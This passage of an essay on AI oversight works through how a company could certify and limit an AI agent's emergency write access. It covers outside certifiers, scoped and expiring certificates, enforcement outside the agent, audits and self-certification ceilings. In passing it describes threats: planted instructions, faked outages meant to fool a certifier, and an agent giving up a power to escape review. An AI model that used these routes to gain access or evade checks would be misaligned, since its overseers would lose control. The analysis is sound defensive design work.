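of all proposals, and u/y of its approvals are wrong. For the single certifier in the earlier example of 1,000 requests, u/y is about 77 percent. The paper's safety theorem assumes that u is zero. It shows that a certifier which never wrongly approves a plan will keep forbidden plans from running, but not how to build one. Liu Yanglet and colleagues offer proofs and a research agenda, without experiments in support.

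In the server example, different evidence probably matters more than a different model. An outside firm that loads the site over its own connection and telephones the engineer itself will not repeat a mistake caused by the agent's network. The company should name the firm in advance, as with doctors who certify incapacity.

A flat fee gives the firm no stake in the answer, but also little reason to be careful. The company could instead charge the firm $2,000 for each wrong approval and $200 for each wrong refusal. These penalties have the same ten-to-one ratio as the company's losses, so under the threshold rule the firm would require the same 91 percent probability before approving write access. It would probably ask for a higher fee in return.

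*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, says that an agent may need a third party's approval before passing permissions to another agent, because it may be able to do a task without knowing enough to judge whether the other agent is trustworthy. The same reasoning applies to an agent's own powers, since an agent that can repair databases may not be able to recognise emergencies. For critical systems, the framework would grant access only for the duration of the task, with approval from a person or third party where appropriate. The paper proposes this framework but does not test it.

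#### Certifying the agent in advance

Some checking can happen long before an outage. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside body certify how independently an agent may operate. Its five levels range from an agent whose user directs every step to one whose user can only watch and switch it off. The developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent stays at or below a particular level, and the outside body runs private tests. The paper sketches one test in which the agent first works alone, and testers then gradually add help from a user until the agent's success rate reaches a set threshold.

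Such a certificate could help a company write the grant, but it can't establish that the site is down tonight. It also applies only to an agent with particular tools in a particular setting. The paper gives a new tool for changing a database as an example of a change that could require renewal. Emergency write access is such a tool, so the outside body would have to test the agent with that access on.

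### An exact power, a limit and an expiry

A certificate should limit which agent may act, what it may do, and for how long. In a database emergency, for example, it could allow a named agent to restore up to 5,000 rows of the orders table from the 2:40 backup until 3:50, without deleting anything. A certificate that reads only "emergency confirmed" would leave the agent free to do anything the database allows.

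Liu Yanglet and colleagues worry that an agent may act on an approval given for an earlier version of a plan, for example by changing the amount of a payment after a person has agreed to it. They would tie each approval to a hash, a short code computed from the plan that changes if the plan does. They also point out that a limit has to cover the whole series of actions. If a policy allows five queries to a protected database, six queries may each look acceptable but together break the rule.

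*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes that the agent prove mathematically that a request satisfies the policy. The request includes the agent's identity, the action, the resource, the context, the policy version, the time and a single-use number that prevents anyone from replaying an old proof. Omitting any of these would create a vulnerability. Without the action, for instance, someone could attach a valid proof to a different command. The proof is "zero-knowledge", so whoever checks it learns that the request qualifies without seeing the private details.

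Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a working example of part of this model, but it omits the context, which is where the outage would appear. Even the complete version would not establish that the site is down, because the agent supplies the context and the proof shows only that the request satisfies the policy given that context. They also distinguish proof that a request had permission from proof of what the software did next, which needs other evidence.

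Narrow certificates take time because repairs rarely go exactly to plan. If the agent finds 6,000 damaged rows, it must go back to the certifier while the site is down. For long tasks, Liu Yanglet and colleagues suggest certifying the plan in stages, with a new check before each irreversible step. If the agent starts a helper, the helper should receive only part of the certified power, as in Ibrahim and Li's design, where authority narrows with every transfer.

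### Enforcement outside the agent

An expiry time is useless if the agent is responsible for observing it. The database or its permission system has to use current information to refuse any write after that time.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes adjusting an agent's permissions as conditions change. Evidence counts towards the agent's authority only if it is valid and applies to present conditions. A trading agent may have passed valid tests in calm markets, but those results no longer justify live trades once prices swing wildly. The system then reduces the agent's authority, even though neither the agent nor the policy has changed. Similarly, a successful rehearsal on a healthy database may not justify letting an agent repair a corrupted one.

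Each change in authority raises a version number. If the system approves an order under version 41 and the order is still in a queue when version 42 takes effect, the system rejects it. Checking the version only when the agent submits a request misses any change made while the order is queued, and checking just before the write leaves a short gap in which authority can still change. Checking it in the same database transaction as the write closes the gap, because the check and the write then succeed or fail together.

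The author built a prototype for simulated trading that reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. The tests did not cover the stronger protection inside a transaction or the gradual expansion of an agent's powers, which is closer to what the server example needs.

An agent may still be using a power when its principal revokes it, as Bucci and Lu note in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. A transaction puts the two events in order but does not determine whether a half-finished repair should continue. The grant must specify what happens, preferably by letting the database undo the unfinished part.

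### Notice, objections and disputes

The permission system should tell the engineer about the certificate, then wait a few minutes before opening the database. In the server example, a five-minute wait costs about $330. Anyone on the engineering team should be able to stop the process without giving a reason.

The company can accept weaker proof of identity for an objection than for a certificate, because a forged objection may cost it $20,000 by prolonging an outage until morning, while a forged certificate may cost $200,000. But too many notices would defeat their purpose, because engineers would tire of them as Claude Code's users tired of permission prompts.

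The grant must also state who holds power during a disagreement. In the DeepMind framework, an agent deposits money before it starts a task, and the client can challenge the result within a fixed period by depositing the same amount. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. This works for disputes over payment for finished work, but a panel can't restore a lost database that has no backup. For emergency access, an objection should end that access at once and leave the interim power in place while people argue. A mistaken objection will then prolong the outage, but cause only a fraction of the full loss.

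### When the certifier does not answer

Bucci and Lu hold that a system should refuse any action it can't confirm as authorised, even during a network outage. They are right about write access, because otherwise an attacker could open the database by cutting off the certifier. But the rule also stops the agent's expanded powers from activating on exactly the nights when an outage is widespread enough to reach the certifier. The company also gains little if everything depends on one firm instead of one engineer.

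It can name a second firm that uses a different network and telephone provider, and a third if the potential losses justify the fees. The interim power should require only the fixed test, not a certifier. The permission system must run somewhere that an outage at the site won't affect. If no certifier responds, the full power stays unavailable. Bucci and Lu acknowledge that refusing also has consequences, and recommend defining in advance when a system may refuse.

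### Audit after the access ends

Soon after the agent finishes its work, someone other than the certifier should compare what it did with what the certificate allowed. Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose making part of this comparison while the agent is working, and having the system halt, undo the change or call for help when the agent departs from its plan.

The audit should also cover refusals. A company that examines only approved requests will find false activations but miss requests that the certifier wrongly refused in real emergencies, so it will tend to keep making the rules stricter. Checking a sample of refusals takes engineers' time and may mean keeping sensitive logs for longer, but it lets the company estimate how often its certifier makes each kind of error.

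### From the outage to the end of access

The whole arrangement might work as follows in the server example.

| Time | Event | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 2:50 | Checks from three cities begin to fail | Read logs and data |
| 2:55 | The failures reach five minutes; the permission system starts contacting the engineer | Also restart servers and run the site from a read-only copy, for one hour |
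| 3:05 | The agent submits a plan to restore damaged orders | No change |
| 3:10 | The engineer has not answered for fifteen minutes; the outside firm loads the site and tries the engineer itself | No change |
| 3:15 | The firm signs a certificate for the plan; the permission system notifies the team | No change |
| 3:20 | Nobody has objected | Also restore up to 5,000 orders |
| 3:50 | The certificate expires | Interim powers only |
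| 3:55 | The interim hour ends | Read logs and data |

The agent's write access ends earlier if the site recovers or anyone objects. If the repair is unfinished at 3:50, the agent needs a new certificate, and the permission system can renew the interim hour if the checks are still failing.

Independent certification delays write access by half an hour here, but the interim power reduces the cost. If losses build up evenly, the first five minutes cost about $333. Over the next 25, the read-only copy prevents three-quarters of the loss, leaving about $417. Letting the agent certify itself at 2:50 would therefore save at most $1,250, including the $500 fee for the outside check. A false activation costs $200,000, or 160 times as much. If the firm would catch the agent's false certificates, self-certification saves money only if the agent issues fewer than one false certificate for every 160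 correct ones.

### The case for limited self-certification

The calculation can instead favour acting before certification when harm is immediate and the remedy is mild. Suppose an agent sees an account copying customer records at three in the morning and can suspend the account for thirty minutes. If certification takes fifteen minutes, the thief may finish before the certifier signs. If the theft would cost $50,000 and a mistaken suspension $200, then under the threshold rule the agent should act whenever the probability of theft is above 0.4 percent.

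At a threshold that low, the agent's overconfidence hardly matters. An agent that puts the probability at 70 percent when it is really 20 percent is still right to suspend the account. Self-attribution bias could later lead it to approve of its own decision to suspend the account, so a person or a separate system should decide whether to extend the suspension.

The strongest support for this kind of self-certification is the ceiling on the agent's powers. Zhang and Zhang point out that if an attacker completely corrupts the agent's evidence, the agent gains powers only up to that ceiling. The company can therefore set the ceiling by working out how much it would lose if the agent used all of those powers on an ordinary night for no reason. With a limit of ten suspensions a night, it would lose $2,000. Without a limit, the agent could close the business by suspending every account, even though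 each suspension could be reversed.

The company should test whether a suspension is reversible instead of relying on the agent's description. The suspension should lapse automatically, and the system should log it where the agent can't edit the record. Zhang and Zhang also warn that an agent's active powers tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because evidence it has already produced continues to count. They recommend removing powers the agent has not used recently.

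Other proposals also match the level of checking to the possible harm. Liu Yanglet and colleagues suggest six tiers, from simple logging for steps with no outside effect to external review for those that could harm a whole system. They warn that a weak certifier could approve a plan that belongs in a higher tier. An agent that chose its own tier could likewise choose one that is too low, so the company has to assign tiers beforehand.

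### Should an agent trusted in an emergency be trusted all the time?

The uniform Act's comments argue that anyone fit to hold a springing power is fit to hold an immediate one. Part of this argument applies to AI agents, and in one respect it is stronger for them. A company can have an agent repair copies of its database thousands of times before the first real outage, whereas a father can't rehearse his own incapacity with the daughter who would act for him.

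But the argument holds only if the agent that acts later is the one the principal chose. Between the grant and the outage, a supplier may replace the model, and the agent may gain new tools or store instructions from a web page. Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant list the changes that leave it valid, and that any other change suspend it, even if the changed agent asks for no more than the old one did. A strict list protects the company, but if someone updates the model on the afternoon before the outage and nobody renews the grant, it will be suspended when the company needs it.

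A trustworthy agent can also be tricked by a planted instruction, and permanent access gives an attacker many more opportunities. If write access is open only during emergencies, for a total of ten hours a year, an attack at a random moment has about a 0.1 percent chance of coming while it is open, compared with 100 percent if access is permanent. An attacker who can fake an outage has a better chance than that, but must also deceive the certifier.

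### Certifying a loss of power

An agent gains nothing by finding that its own powers should shrink, just as a president gains nothing by declaring an inability under section 3 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. Wrongly giving up write access also costs less than wrongly keeping it. If r is the probability that the emergency is over, keeping access has an expected cost of r × $200,000, and giving it up has an expected cost of (1 − r) × $20,000. The agent should therefore give up access once r exceeds 20,000/220,000, or about 9 percent. Because gaining access requires 91 percent confidence in the emergency, a modest doubt is enough reason to return it.

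The permission system should accept such a finding at once, without outside approval. Unlike a president, though, an AI agent should need a new certificate to take the power back. An offer to exchange powers, such as giving up database access in return for internet access, is a request for a new power, and Zhang and Zhang's rules require evidence for it. The agent should also remain subject to logging and review after giving up a power, since it could otherwise escape scrutiny by giving up the power just after a bad repair.

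Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies a similar idea on a larger scale. It says that Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has compromised its chain of authority, for example by stealing the model. Even then, Claude should not deceive or sabotage anyone, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining. Claude may thus certify a condition for doing less, but that finding gives it no new powers to fight whoever is in control.

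Withdrawal can do harm too. An attacker can make a defending agent stop its work by persuading it that its owner is an impostor. Requiring strong evidence makes this deception harder. An agent that stops in the middle of a repair may leave customers' orders half restored. The permission system can finish or undo the current transaction before it closes the database, then alert a person that the agent has stopped.
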